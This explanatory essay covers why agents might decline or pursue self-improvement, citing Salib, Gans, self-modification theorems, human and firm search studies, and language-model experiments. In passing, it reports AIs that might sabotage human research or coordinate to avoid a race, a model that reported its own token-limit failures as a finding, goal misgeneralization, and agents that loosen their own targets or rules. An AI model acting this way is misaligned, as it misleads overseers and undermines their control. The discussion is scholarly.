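An agent may pass up an upgrade because it would take too many resources or because the agent never notices it. It may also refuse an obvious upgrade that takes few resources, because it doubts that the upgraded agent would keep its goal. Suppose the purchasing program saves its owner $1,000 a year and could save $1,500 with a better planner, but the rewritten program might pursue something else and save nothing. The upgrade is then worth making only if the program assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to its goal surviving.

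### A successor with different goals

The legal scholar Peter Salib makes the fullest case for declining to upgrade in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, posted in 2023 and published in 2024. Many people worry that a more capable AI could have goals that conflict with theirs and be too powerful to stop. Salib argues that an AI deciding whether to build a more capable AI has the same reason to worry.

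An AI might have a goal that counts only the paperclips it makes itself. If it builds a more capable successor and copies this goal into it, the successor's goal will count only the paperclips the successor makes. The two would then compete for metal, and the successor would probably win.

The original could avoid this by having both systems work toward a single shared score. Salib answers that a trained AI may have learned a different goal that happened to earn a high score during training, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took a key. The training environment always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

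A paperclip maker might likewise come to value bending metal because bending earned it a high score. A successor trained on the same score might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but it would use up metal that the original wants to bend. The original couldn't easily copy its learned goal into the successor, because training spreads that goal across billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to interpret. It would have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its maker intends. Salib thinks this would be roughly as hard for an AI as it is for people.

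The argument is weaker for software whose goal is written out in code. The purchasing program could copy the line that sets its goal of minimizing the price, then check that the copy is there. But if the new planner is a trained network, that line only determines how the network is scored during training, and the network may learn a different goal.

### Which ability comes first

In Salib's account, whether an AI upgrades itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning an improved version with its present goals.

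| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves until it recognizes the risk, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves as far as it can without pausing | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
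| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved system, because each step seems to require everything the one before it does and something more. To recognize the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it must also be able to do advanced machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, since most ways of building a more capable AI would not give it the right goals.

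Salib also pointed out that most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. OpenAI's GPT-4 could also explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had some influence over it.

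Developers have used versions of Claude and ChatGPT to help create later ones. These models can explain why an agent might decline to upgrade itself, but explaining a risk when asked does not mean they weigh it before acting.

The argument that an agent will recognize the risk before it can improve itself also assumes that improvement takes original research. An agent can install a planner that somebody else wrote, or rent a second server, without doing any research. The purchasing program could do both without knowing that it has a goal a successor might not share. For upgrades like these, the ability to improve can come well before the ability to recognize the risk. Salib sets aside improvement by luck and the use of narrow AI tools to improve other systems, because the paper is about agents that improve themselves deliberately.

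An agent that would rather not upgrade itself might still do so for fear that its rivals will. Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can. Only a few AIs may be capable of self-improvement at first, and they might be able to show one another their code or predict what an exact copy would do. They might also sabotage human research, partly because people tend to stop running old models when better ones appear. But an agent that expects its owner to replace it soon has less to lose by risking an upgrade.

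*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* gives AI systems another reason for restraint. It argues that people could lose control of AI without any particular system gaining it. The result might be a competition for survival that is almost as bad for the AI systems as for people.

### A paperclip maker that leaves its helper switched off

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion with a model in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones own. In the model, an AI that makes paperclips starts with no power but can spend resources to gain some.

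Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and the AI must spend 40y² units to become stronger than a fraction y of them. The AI always gains more from the next person than it spends to overpower them, so it takes all 100 units and has 60 left after spending 40. If it must spend 100y² units instead, it stops halfway, taking 50 units, spending 25 and keeping 25.

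Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in gaining power. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would take its resources, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore does better to leave the specialist switched off and make paperclips with the resources it already has.

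The agent could try giving the specialist the goal of handing over all the resources it acquires. Gans expects the specialist to keep some anyway. The specialist could never be certain that its job was finished, so it would have a reason to stay switched on and keep gaining power. Gans compares this to Bostrom's example of an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips and keeps recounting them.

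But Gans's paperclip maker does switch on research AIs, which may discover how to make paperclips from materials it couldn't use before. These AIs have no power to seize anything, so the paperclip maker can withhold resources from them if necessary. A better planner for the purchasing program could be a helper of this kind. So even if Gans is right, an agent can refuse to seek power and still make its search much larger.

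According to *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Gans's model depends on two strong assumptions: an AI must use specialized helpers to improve itself, and it can't align them. Gans leaves open whether an AI could instead rewrite itself and keep its original goal, which would remove the reason for restraint.

*AI and the paperclip problem*, a forum post about Gans's paper, objects that an AI could copy the code that describes its goal. A commenter replied that the code might not be in a separate module that the AI could reuse. The post also argues that the AI wouldn't need to be confident that an upgrade would preserve its goal. Suppose it can make 1,000 paperclips as it is, or a trillion if it upgrades and keeps its goal. If it values each paperclip equally, it should upgrade as long as the chance of keeping its goal is better than one in a billion.

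The calculation changes when the goal has a ceiling. Suppose an agent is 98 percent sure of making the nine paperclips it wants and would gain nothing from a tenth. It should refuse any rewrite that has more than a 2 percent chance of replacing its goal, since even a perfect planner could add only 2 percentage points. The risk of a changed goal therefore restrains agents that already have modest goals and good prospects of achieving them much more than it restrains an agent that has an open-ended goal and is mild only because its search is small.

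### More speed with the same goal

An agent can also improve its search without retraining itself or building a successor, by taking more time, moving to a faster processor or running on more machines. These upgrades keep the same program, so they are much less likely to change the agent's goal. If the purchasing program rents a server that lets it compare ten thousand offers instead of ten, it will still look for the lowest price. Everitt and colleagues also mention changes that shorten an agent's computation time while leaving its behaviour essentially the same.

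In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib describes hardware upgrades as a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement. To upgrade its hardware, an AI would have to carry out many complicated actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, so people would have a better chance of noticing and stopping it.

This doesn't apply to an agent that can rent computation. It needs an account and some money, and the provider has already built the factory and the data centre. Salib mentions elsewhere in the paper that a capable AI might obtain additional hardware over the internet. The owner could still notice the rental bill or refuse to pay it, but that limit comes from the owner and gives the agent no reason of its own to refuse the upgrade.

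Salib's other answer is that extra speed might itself change an agent's priorities. A person simulated on a computer at far more than the brain's normal speed would find the outside world extremely slow, solve problems differently, and give up different things by spending an hour on a task. Salib suggests that a much faster AI could differ from its slower self in the same way.

Some of these differences are changes in behaviour, not in goals. The agent began choosing the drastic plan B on a faster processor because B served its original goal better. The owner might object to the change, but the agent would have no reason to. Salib's concern is stronger for an agent that keeps learning as it runs, since more experience could alter what it values. A program whose goal and learned weights stay fixed doesn't face that risk when it moves to a faster machine.

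Making copies of itself is riskier for an agent than increasing its speed. Salib notes that if an AI wants to maximize the amount of metal that it bends itself, its copies would become competitors, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. An agent could reduce these risks by giving each copy one short task and deleting the copy afterward. If the purchasing program made a hundred copies that each spent a minute requesting quotes, the copies would have little chance to develop their own aims.

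A larger search can harm an agent that can't judge its options accurately, even if its goal hasn't changed. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 advertises the lowest price in the market and never delivers, and a purchasing program can't distinguish such suppliers from honest ones. If it compares ten offers, it has about a 1 percent chance of encountering such a supplier. If it compares ten thousand, it will almost certainly encounter one and choose it. A program whose goal is to obtain cheap brackets would do better with the smaller search. But it would have to identify the problem to decline the upgrade for this reason, and it could also solve the problem by checking suppliers' records before ordering.

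An agent that does recognize the danger of a changed goal may want more computation as a result. Salib thinks the most likely sequence is that the AI has to solve alignment before it can safely improve itself. Faster hardware would help with that research, so an agent that refuses to retrain itself could still have a strong reason to rent more servers.

### What an agent can lose by rewriting itself

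Everitt and colleagues studied the danger mathematically, using agents that can rewrite themselves in any way at every step. Each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will follow next. A policy specifies what to do after any possible history. The result depends on how the agent judges its future.

An agent that judges a rewrite by whatever goal it will have later has a reason to adopt a goal that is always satisfied, much as the purchasing program might raise its $5 target to $500. If the agent instead uses its present goal but ignores how the rewrite will change its later actions, it is indifferent between good and bad rewrites and may damage itself by accident.

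An agent avoids both problems if it judges each rewrite by its present goal and correctly predicts the effects. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with the best policy, any policy it later switches to will serve the original goal equally well in the situations it actually reaches. The ability to rewrite itself therefore does not make it worse at pursuing that goal.

The agent doesn't gain anything either, because it was already choosing the best possible actions. The agents that would gain most from a search upgrade don't meet the theorem's conditions. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent might remove a rule that makes it explore unfamiliar actions if following the rule lowers its expected utility. The purchasing program could delete an added $5 target for the same reason.

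Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the model to agents that make mistakes. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. Its first choice, which includes the choice of its next policy, may fall short of the best available by up to ε in total expected value. By step t, the expected value it loses from then on, compared with keeping its first policy, can be as large as

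min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most the agent could ever earn, so the agent can't lose more than that. The first term grows with t because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ from step t onward counts as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ at the start, so the agent's first choice can lead to a loss of ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup> at step t and still be within ε of the best.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.10 at step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. For example, an agent might keep replacing its policy with a new one, where the first 66 policies earn 1 per step and all the later ones earn nothing. Discounted to the start, this loss is only 0.0096, so the first choice is within the permitted error. At step 67, the agent loses the full 10 it could still have earned.

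A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss takes about 230 steps to reach 0.10. An agent that can't rewrite itself doesn't deteriorate in this comparison, but only because Tětek and colleagues assume that its choices stay within ε of the best in every situation. They assume this of the self-modifying agent only at the start.

When an agent's errors are in its knowledge rather than its choices, its possible loss does not grow over time. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01. With γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2. If its predictions of what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01 in probability, it can lose at most about 1.65. Both limits are much larger than the imperfect chooser's initial 0.01, but the imperfect chooser's possible loss exceeds 0.2 by step 30 and 1.65 by step 50. An agent with slightly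 wrong knowledge keeps making the best choices according to that knowledge, so it never switches to a policy that looks worse to it.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 when the correct value is 0.99. It can earn a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. It values these options at about 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first. At γ = 0.99, they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2.

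These results show how much an agent could lose in the worst case if it can adopt any policy at any time and nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. Renting a faster server is a much narrower change than replacing one's whole policy, so it would not necessarily cause the same losses.

The results don't show that a limited agent would foresee the loss and decline to modify itself. In the example above, even an agent that foresaw everything would value the loss at less than 0.01 when it made its first choice, because the damage comes so late. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its limits would be subject to the same errors.

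Better search would reduce those errors, but it would mostly delay the possible loss. If an upgrade cut ε from 0.01 to 0.001 in the example with γ = 0.9, the possible loss would reach its maximum at step 89 instead of step 67.

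## How people and firms change their search when costs and results change

People and firms are limited searchers that researchers can observe, unlike most of the agents discussed so far, which exist only in arguments and models. Experimenters have varied how hard options are to examine, how much is at stake and how long people may think. Company accounts show what firms do after good and bad years.

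### When people stop looking

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, paid students at New York University to pick one dollar amount from a list of 10, 20 or 40 options. They wrote each amount in words as a calculation with three or seven additions and subtractions, so students had to do the arithmetic to find out what an option was worth. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35, and the instructions included a graph of how common each value was.

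In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the largest amount almost 38 percent of the time and gave up $3.12 on average, or 17 percent of the largest amount. When the list had 40 long sums, they missed the largest amount 65 percent of the time.

In a second experiment, with 76 students, the computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid whatever amount the student had selected at that moment. This gave students a reason to always select the best amount they had found so far, which let the researchers follow the search as it happened. Most students moved from smaller amounts to larger ones, as people do when they search one option at a time. Those who found a large amount early stopped early, while the others kept searching, so students weren't simply stopping after a set time. Caplin and colleagues estimated a stopping threshold for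 each kind of list, using the 68 students who most clearly searched one option at a time.

| Options in the list | Threshold, three operations per sum | Threshold, seven operations per sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds fit about 86 percent of the students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and about 78 percent when they were long, compared with 50 percent for random stopping.

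The students settled for less when each option took more work, as would an agent whose threshold depends on the effort of checking an option. If we ignore the random payment time, we can use the stopping formula to estimate roughly how much they disliked the work. In lists of 10, a threshold of $9.54 is best for someone who would pay about 36 cents to avoid doing one more sum, and $6.36 is best for someone who would pay about 81 cents. The second amount is a little over twice the first, and the long sums have a little over twice as many operations as the short ones, so these estimates are plausible.

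The formula can't explain why the threshold rose with the length of the list. The best threshold depends on the effort per option and the distribution of values, and neither changed when the list grew from 10 options to 40. If effort alone explained the rise from $9.54 to $15.54, the same kind of sum would have to feel like 36 cents' worth of work in a short list and 8 cents' worth in a long one. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where looking at more of a large selection teaches people what is available. An agent with this habit could become more demanding just because its list of options was longer.

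The students were also less responsive than an ideal searcher to the passage of time. In the second experiment, a late discovery was less likely to count toward the payment, so the best threshold fell as time passed, but a falling threshold fitted the students' choices no better than a constant one. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, found the opposite mistake in a simulated job search. The best policy was to hold out for the same wage throughout, but participants' lowest acceptable wage fell sharply as they searched. One explanation the researchers examined is that people react to the search costs they have already incurred, which McCall's job seeker would ignore.

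Students also stopped short of the best option when they had all the time they wanted. Caplin and colleagues gave another 29 students the first task with a two-minute limit. Averaged across the six kinds of list, these students missed the best amount 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for those without a limit. Removing the limit may have helped a little, although the two groups contained different people. But students without a limit still missed often, so their own thresholds probably caused more of the misses than the time limit did.

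A tighter limit makes people act more like the purchasing program that takes the best of ten offers. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between items. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but the first items they looked at were no better than random ones.

### Paying to think ahead

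In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022), 208 people recruited online guided a spider through a maze in which each stop added or subtracted points. Players could plan by clicking on stops beforehand to see their values, losing either 1 or 5 points per click. For some players, the values were between −6 and 6. Others could lose as many as 1,000 points at a single stop.

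In the small-stakes game, players made an average of 2.59 clicks per round when a click cost 1 point and 0.64 when it cost 5. In the high-stakes game, the averages were 5.69 and 5.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five points matter little to someone who might lose 1,000. A researcher who had run only the high-stakes game might have concluded that the cost of a click doesn't affect how much people plan.

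The players needed practice to reach these levels, clicking gradually more in the high-stakes game and less in the small-stakes one over 35 rounds. He and colleagues think people learn how much to plan by gradually adjusting their habits according to how well each round went. Each player faced the same price throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people respond when planning suddenly becomes cheaper. The sums were also tiny, since a point was worth a fifth of a cent.

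Chess players have to ration their thinking because they lose if their clock runs out. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games. They used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players spent longer on positions where the deep search helped more, and better players did so more strongly. Skilled players therefore seem to be better at choosing when to search further, as well as better at searching.

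Practice can also make each step of thought easier. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model of search to each person's moves to estimate how many moves ahead that person planned. The estimate rose by about one move among thirty people who played five sessions against computer opponents, and by nearly as much among 1,000 users of a phone app over 100 games.

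The players in the laboratory also moved faster in later sessions. In a separate memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game, which may let them evaluate more positions per second. If so, practice would make their search faster. The players used part of the time they saved to look further ahead, although their goal was still to win.

Extra depth doesn't always lead to better play. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people searched an estimated 0.6 or so of a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but played no better. They also overlooked more features of the board when they had more time, which may have cancelled the benefit. The depth estimates are lower under a version of the model that stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change, though they still rise with practice.

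People can also make planning easier by dividing up a problem. For example, a driver might first work out how to reach the motorway, then plan the rest of the journey from there. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as choosing subgoals that reduce their planning effort, and the model predicted their choices well in a large experiment. Of the behaviour in these experiments, dividing up a problem comes closest to people upgrading their own search.

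### Firms that miss their targets

In the early 1960s, Richard Cyert and James March applied Simon's ideas to companies. In their account, managers compare the firm's results with an aspiration level. If results fall short, they look for a solution, and they stop looking once results recover. Researchers call this problemistic search. Firms can also search when nothing is wrong. A successful firm builds up slack, meaning more money and staff than it needs for its current output, and managers can use it for projects they would turn down in a lean year.

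The options that managers consider are hard to count, so researchers often use spending on research and development to measure how much a firm searches. This spending pays people to come up with possible products and methods and test them before the firm commits to any. *Determinants of Firms' Backward- and Forward-Looking R&D Search Behavior* uses this measure for US manufacturers between 1980 and 2001, and finds that firms respond to expected results as well as past ones. Part of the money also improves the firm's later searches, because laboratories and trained researchers can serve many projects.

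The usual measure of a firm's search is research intensity, or research spending as a share of sales. This measure can change even when the firm's search doesn't. If a firm with sales of $100 million spends $5 million on research, its intensity is 5 percent. If its sales fall to $80 million and it keeps spending $5 million, its intensity rises to 6.25 percent.

In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, Greve (2003) tested Cyert and March's account on shipbuilders. High performance reduced their research intensity, while high slack increased it. Success can therefore lower a firm's research spending by removing the pressure to find a solution, but it can also raise spending by providing money for other projects.

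Problemistic search resembles the behaviour of an agent with a fixed target, at least while the firm's aspiration level doesn't change. Such an agent's restraint depends on its circumstances. If steel prices rise and no supplier offers brackets for under $5, the purchasing program with a $5 target has to keep searching. Slack search is closer to the behaviour of an agent whose threshold depends on the cost of searching. Spare money and staff make another project easier to take on, so a firm can keep searching after it has met its target.

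Greve also found that high performance reduced the number of innovations firms launched, and argued that poor results make managers more willing to take risks. A firm that is doing well could therefore use its slack to develop drastic plans but not act on them until it has a bad year.

### How well the pattern holds up

*Unfinished business* (2023) combined 205 studies covering about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. Firms responded more the further they fell below their targets, but the average correlation was only −0.076, which corresponds to less than 1 percent of the variation in their responses. The analysis found no clear overall effect for firms above their targets. Some studies found that these firms responded less as their results improved and others found that they responded more, as one might expect if success makes firms content but also gives them spare resources.

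*Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Organizational Responsiveness Relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combined 156 studies and found average effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the kind of firm, target and response. These averages cover risk-taking and changes of strategy as well as search. Another version of the analysis, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, found stronger evidence for searching than for reorganizing after poor results.

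Some firms do less when they fall short of a target. *Unfinished business* cites a 2006 study by Pino Audia and Greve that found this, and two explanations they later proposed. Managers may focus on keeping the firm alive instead of reaching the target, or they may persuade themselves that the results aren't so bad. The second response is much like the purchasing program raising its own target.

### Do targets rise after success?

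A firm that raises its target after every success will be satisfied only briefly. Simon, Cyert and March all expected aspirations to adapt to experience. Research on firms gives weaker evidence for this than it may seem to, because researchers seldom see the target managers have in mind and usually calculate one from the past results of the firm and of similar firms.

If the calculated target moves halfway toward each year's result, a firm that starts with a target of 10 percent and earns 14 percent every year will have targets of 12, 13 and 13.5 percent over the next three years. The researchers' formula produces this rise. If the firm's research spending follows the calculated target, that is indirect evidence that its managers have become harder to satisfy, but they may have kept their own target unchanged and responded to something else.

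The laboratory experiments don't fill this gap. The job seekers in the study by Brown and colleagues lowered their standards during a long search, which fits the other half of Simon's account. The students at New York University set higher thresholds for longer lists, but the researchers didn't test whether a good result in one round made them more demanding in the next.

A firm's target can also rise without any success of its own. Some firms compare themselves with similar firms and others with the best performers, and a firm that measures itself against the leader has to aim higher whenever the leader improves. In a meta-analysis, Daniela Blettner found that firms respond differently depending on which comparison is used to judge their results, especially when they are above target.

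### How machines differ from people and firms

People get tired and lose concentration. In the board game, longer time limits led to deeper planning but more oversights. A program can make its thousandth comparison as accurately as its first, so it may gain more from a larger search budget than a person would. But fatigue doesn't fully explain why people stop searching early. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that their students chose worse as a session went on, yet the students still stopped early.

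A firm's owners can influence how much it searches. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, studied US manufacturers from 1979 to 2005 and argued that scrutiny by financial analysts can restrain managers who would otherwise set research budgets to suit themselves. Markovitch and O'Brien (2021), in *When capital markets discount R&D expenditures*, suggest that investors react cautiously to rising research intensity because it often means a firm is in trouble. A research budget may therefore reflect what shareholders will tolerate, much as the manufacturer's account limits the purchasing program to ten inquiries.

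Pressure from rivals can also keep a firm searching when its managers would rather stop, because a company that is content with modest profits may lose customers to one that isn't. A purchasing program with no competitors doesn't face that pressure, although its owner might.

The laboratory experiments also left out the choice that matters most for search upgrades, which is whether to buy a tool that would make all later searches easier. Participants could look at more options or think for longer, but they had no such tool to buy. Firms can buy one, but their accounts rarely separate that spending from the cost of developing a particular product.

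## Experiments with AI systems that control or improve their own search

Researchers can study search upgrades more directly in AI systems than in people or firms, because a language model's search runs on software that the researchers or the model can change. Researchers can also give a model more inference compute (the computation it uses while answering) or let it choose how much to use.

Researchers can observe when a model stops if they let it choose how much effort to put in. Experiments that tell a system to rewrite its own program let them measure how much its search improves, but they don't learn whether it would have tried the rewrite without being told to.

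### What more computation adds

More reasoning usually improves performance but sometimes makes it worse. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the models' scores rose. They also cite four studies from 2025 in which longer reasoning made performance worse. In tests of newer models on a personal website, *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others*, some models scored about 5 points higher at the highest effort setting, while others did worse.

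A model can also make several attempts at the same task. In those tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 55.3 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 67.6 percent within five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts would have solved about 98 percent. The model evidently kept failing on many of the same tasks, so a sixth attempt would probably add little. An agent that couldn't tell which of its five attempts was right would gain less from the extra attempts.

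Replacing an agent's model can help more than giving the old model a bigger budget. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. In a statement published with the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra beat the human benchmark for efficient use of actions on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores unfamiliar environments. A developer can give an agent this kind of upgrade by switching it to the new model, whether or not the agent would have sought one.

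### Models that stop at the wrong time

An agent that judged the value of computation well would reason for longer only when that was likely to improve its answer. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model, then compared the answers that used more reasoning than usual for that question with those that used less. The two groups were about equally accurate. The result was similar when models fixed software problems, where the researchers measured the number of actions instead of the length of the reasoning.

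The longer runs therefore used more computation without getting better results, which suggests that the length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how much the reasoning helped. The model might still have been right to continue in those runs, since an attempt that starts badly may need extra steps to catch up.

Models can also stop before their work is good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested six models on work that its staff do. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

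*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A second run with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

These models stopped early, as a satisficer might, but their work wasn't good enough. The cause could be poor judgment about their own work, rather than a modest target or the amount of compute that search requires. If so, a model that gets better at spotting its own mistakes will search for longer, even if each step of the search takes as much compute as before.

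Some models also search too narrowly. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) tested language models on optimization problems, where they repeatedly proposed solutions and tried to improve the score. The models searched greedily and explored little of the solution space. This was enough when a problem had many good solutions, but when the best solutions were isolated, the models did worse than CMA-ES, a standard optimization algorithm. A version that combined a language model with a tree search explored the most space on every task, so a developer can make a model's search much broader by adding a well-known algorithm around it.

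*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found similar problems in decisions about tools. It gave models a web search tool for answering factual questions. Using the tool helped on average, but the models' choices about when to use it were far from optimal. The worse a model would do alone, the more it can gain from a tool, so it has to judge its own ignorance as well as the tool's usefulness.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) tested whether the model qwen-plus could choose which tools to acquire, given a task and a list of tools with their costs. The model chose poorly. A separate test on retail tasks measured how much a missing tool can matter. When an agent lacked one tool it needed, its success rate fell from 67 to 24 percent. It also made fewer tool calls, 5.0 per task instead of 6.6, so counting only calls would have made it look more efficient.

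The theory of cost-set thresholds assumes that an agent compares the cost of searching with the expected gain, but current models often do this badly. A model that gives little weight to cost may not search more when computation becomes cheaper, but its developers can still raise its budget or train it to reason for longer.

### Keeping to a target

An agent with a fixed target should stop once it reaches it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do this over a long series of decisions.

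In the simplest game, the model had to keep a number close to a target. On each turn it could add any whole number from zero upward, and the game then raised or lowered the total at random. The model earned one point for each unit it added. If the total ended up more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance, so adding too much was a bad strategy. Each model played ten games of 100 turns, and both mostly kept the number near the target.

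They did much worse with two independent numbers, each with a target of 100. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both under control at first, then began adding more and more to the second. By turn 98, it was adding 320 to a number already more than 10,000 above its target. That addition earned 320 points, but the penalty was more than 100,000. The model was shown the reward and the penalty separately on every turn, so it had the information it needed to stop.

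The failures often came late. In another game, the same model kept both numbers close to their targets for 41 turns, so a 40-turn test would not have shown the failure. By the end, the second number was more than 200 above its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not vary how much the models could search, so their experiment can't show that a bigger search budget causes this behaviour. It does show that stating a target in a model's instructions is different from building the target into an agent's decision rule. The model may understand the target and follow it for a while, then do something else.

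The researchers suggest that a model might start copying its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, or might fall back on maximizing because its training usually rewarded higher scores. In a different game, where the model had to balance two totals, explicitly telling it to keep them balanced improved its performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

Repetition can also lead a model to take less than it could. In a game about harvesting a renewable food supply, GPT-4o mini settled into a repeating cycle of taking 2, 3 and 4 units. Near the end, the supply was at its maximum of 20 and growing back fast enough that the model could have taken 5 units every turn without the supply falling. It was probably repeating a pattern rather than deliberately holding back.

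Both models are old and small by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of the failures but don't report how often each one occurred. The experiment is more useful as a warning about testing bounded goals, because a model can pass with one target but fail with two, or pass for 40 turns but fail by the hundredth.

### Does longer reasoning make errors more consistent?

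A larger search could make a badly directed agent more dangerous if it helped the agent pursue the wrong outcome consistently. It would be less likely to have that effect if the agent made different mistakes each time. Hägele and colleagues investigated this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, and its variance and mean squared error are both 9. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used a version of this measure for multiple-choice questions and similar measures for other tasks.

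The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a bigger budget may give a model more room to go back and correct itself. A model that happens to reason for an unusually long time may instead be wandering. Only comparing long answers with short ones could therefore give the wrong idea of how more compute affects an agent.

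How the agent uses that compute also matters. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If a model's error consists of 4 units from bias and 6 from variance, averaging six answers reduces the variance to 1. The total error falls from 10 to 5, but the share from bias rises from 40 to 80 percent. The model's errors become smaller overall but more consistently in one direction.

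An agent acting in the world can't always do this. The purchasing program can compare six draft orders before sending one, but it can't send six orders and average the results. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That prediction is less reassuring for an agent with a badly written goal. Hägele and colleagues measured errors against correct answers on tasks they believed were well specified. If the purchasing program finds the cheapest bracket on the market, it has followed its instructions correctly, even if the supplier skips safety tests. The researchers acknowledge that when training objectives are poorly specified, the gap between the stated and intended objectives could become the main source of error as models make fewer errors of other kinds.

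### Systems that rewrite their own search

Language models don't necessarily improve with practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and showed little sign of learning from experience. Self-improving systems get around this by storing what works as code, so later attempts can start from it.

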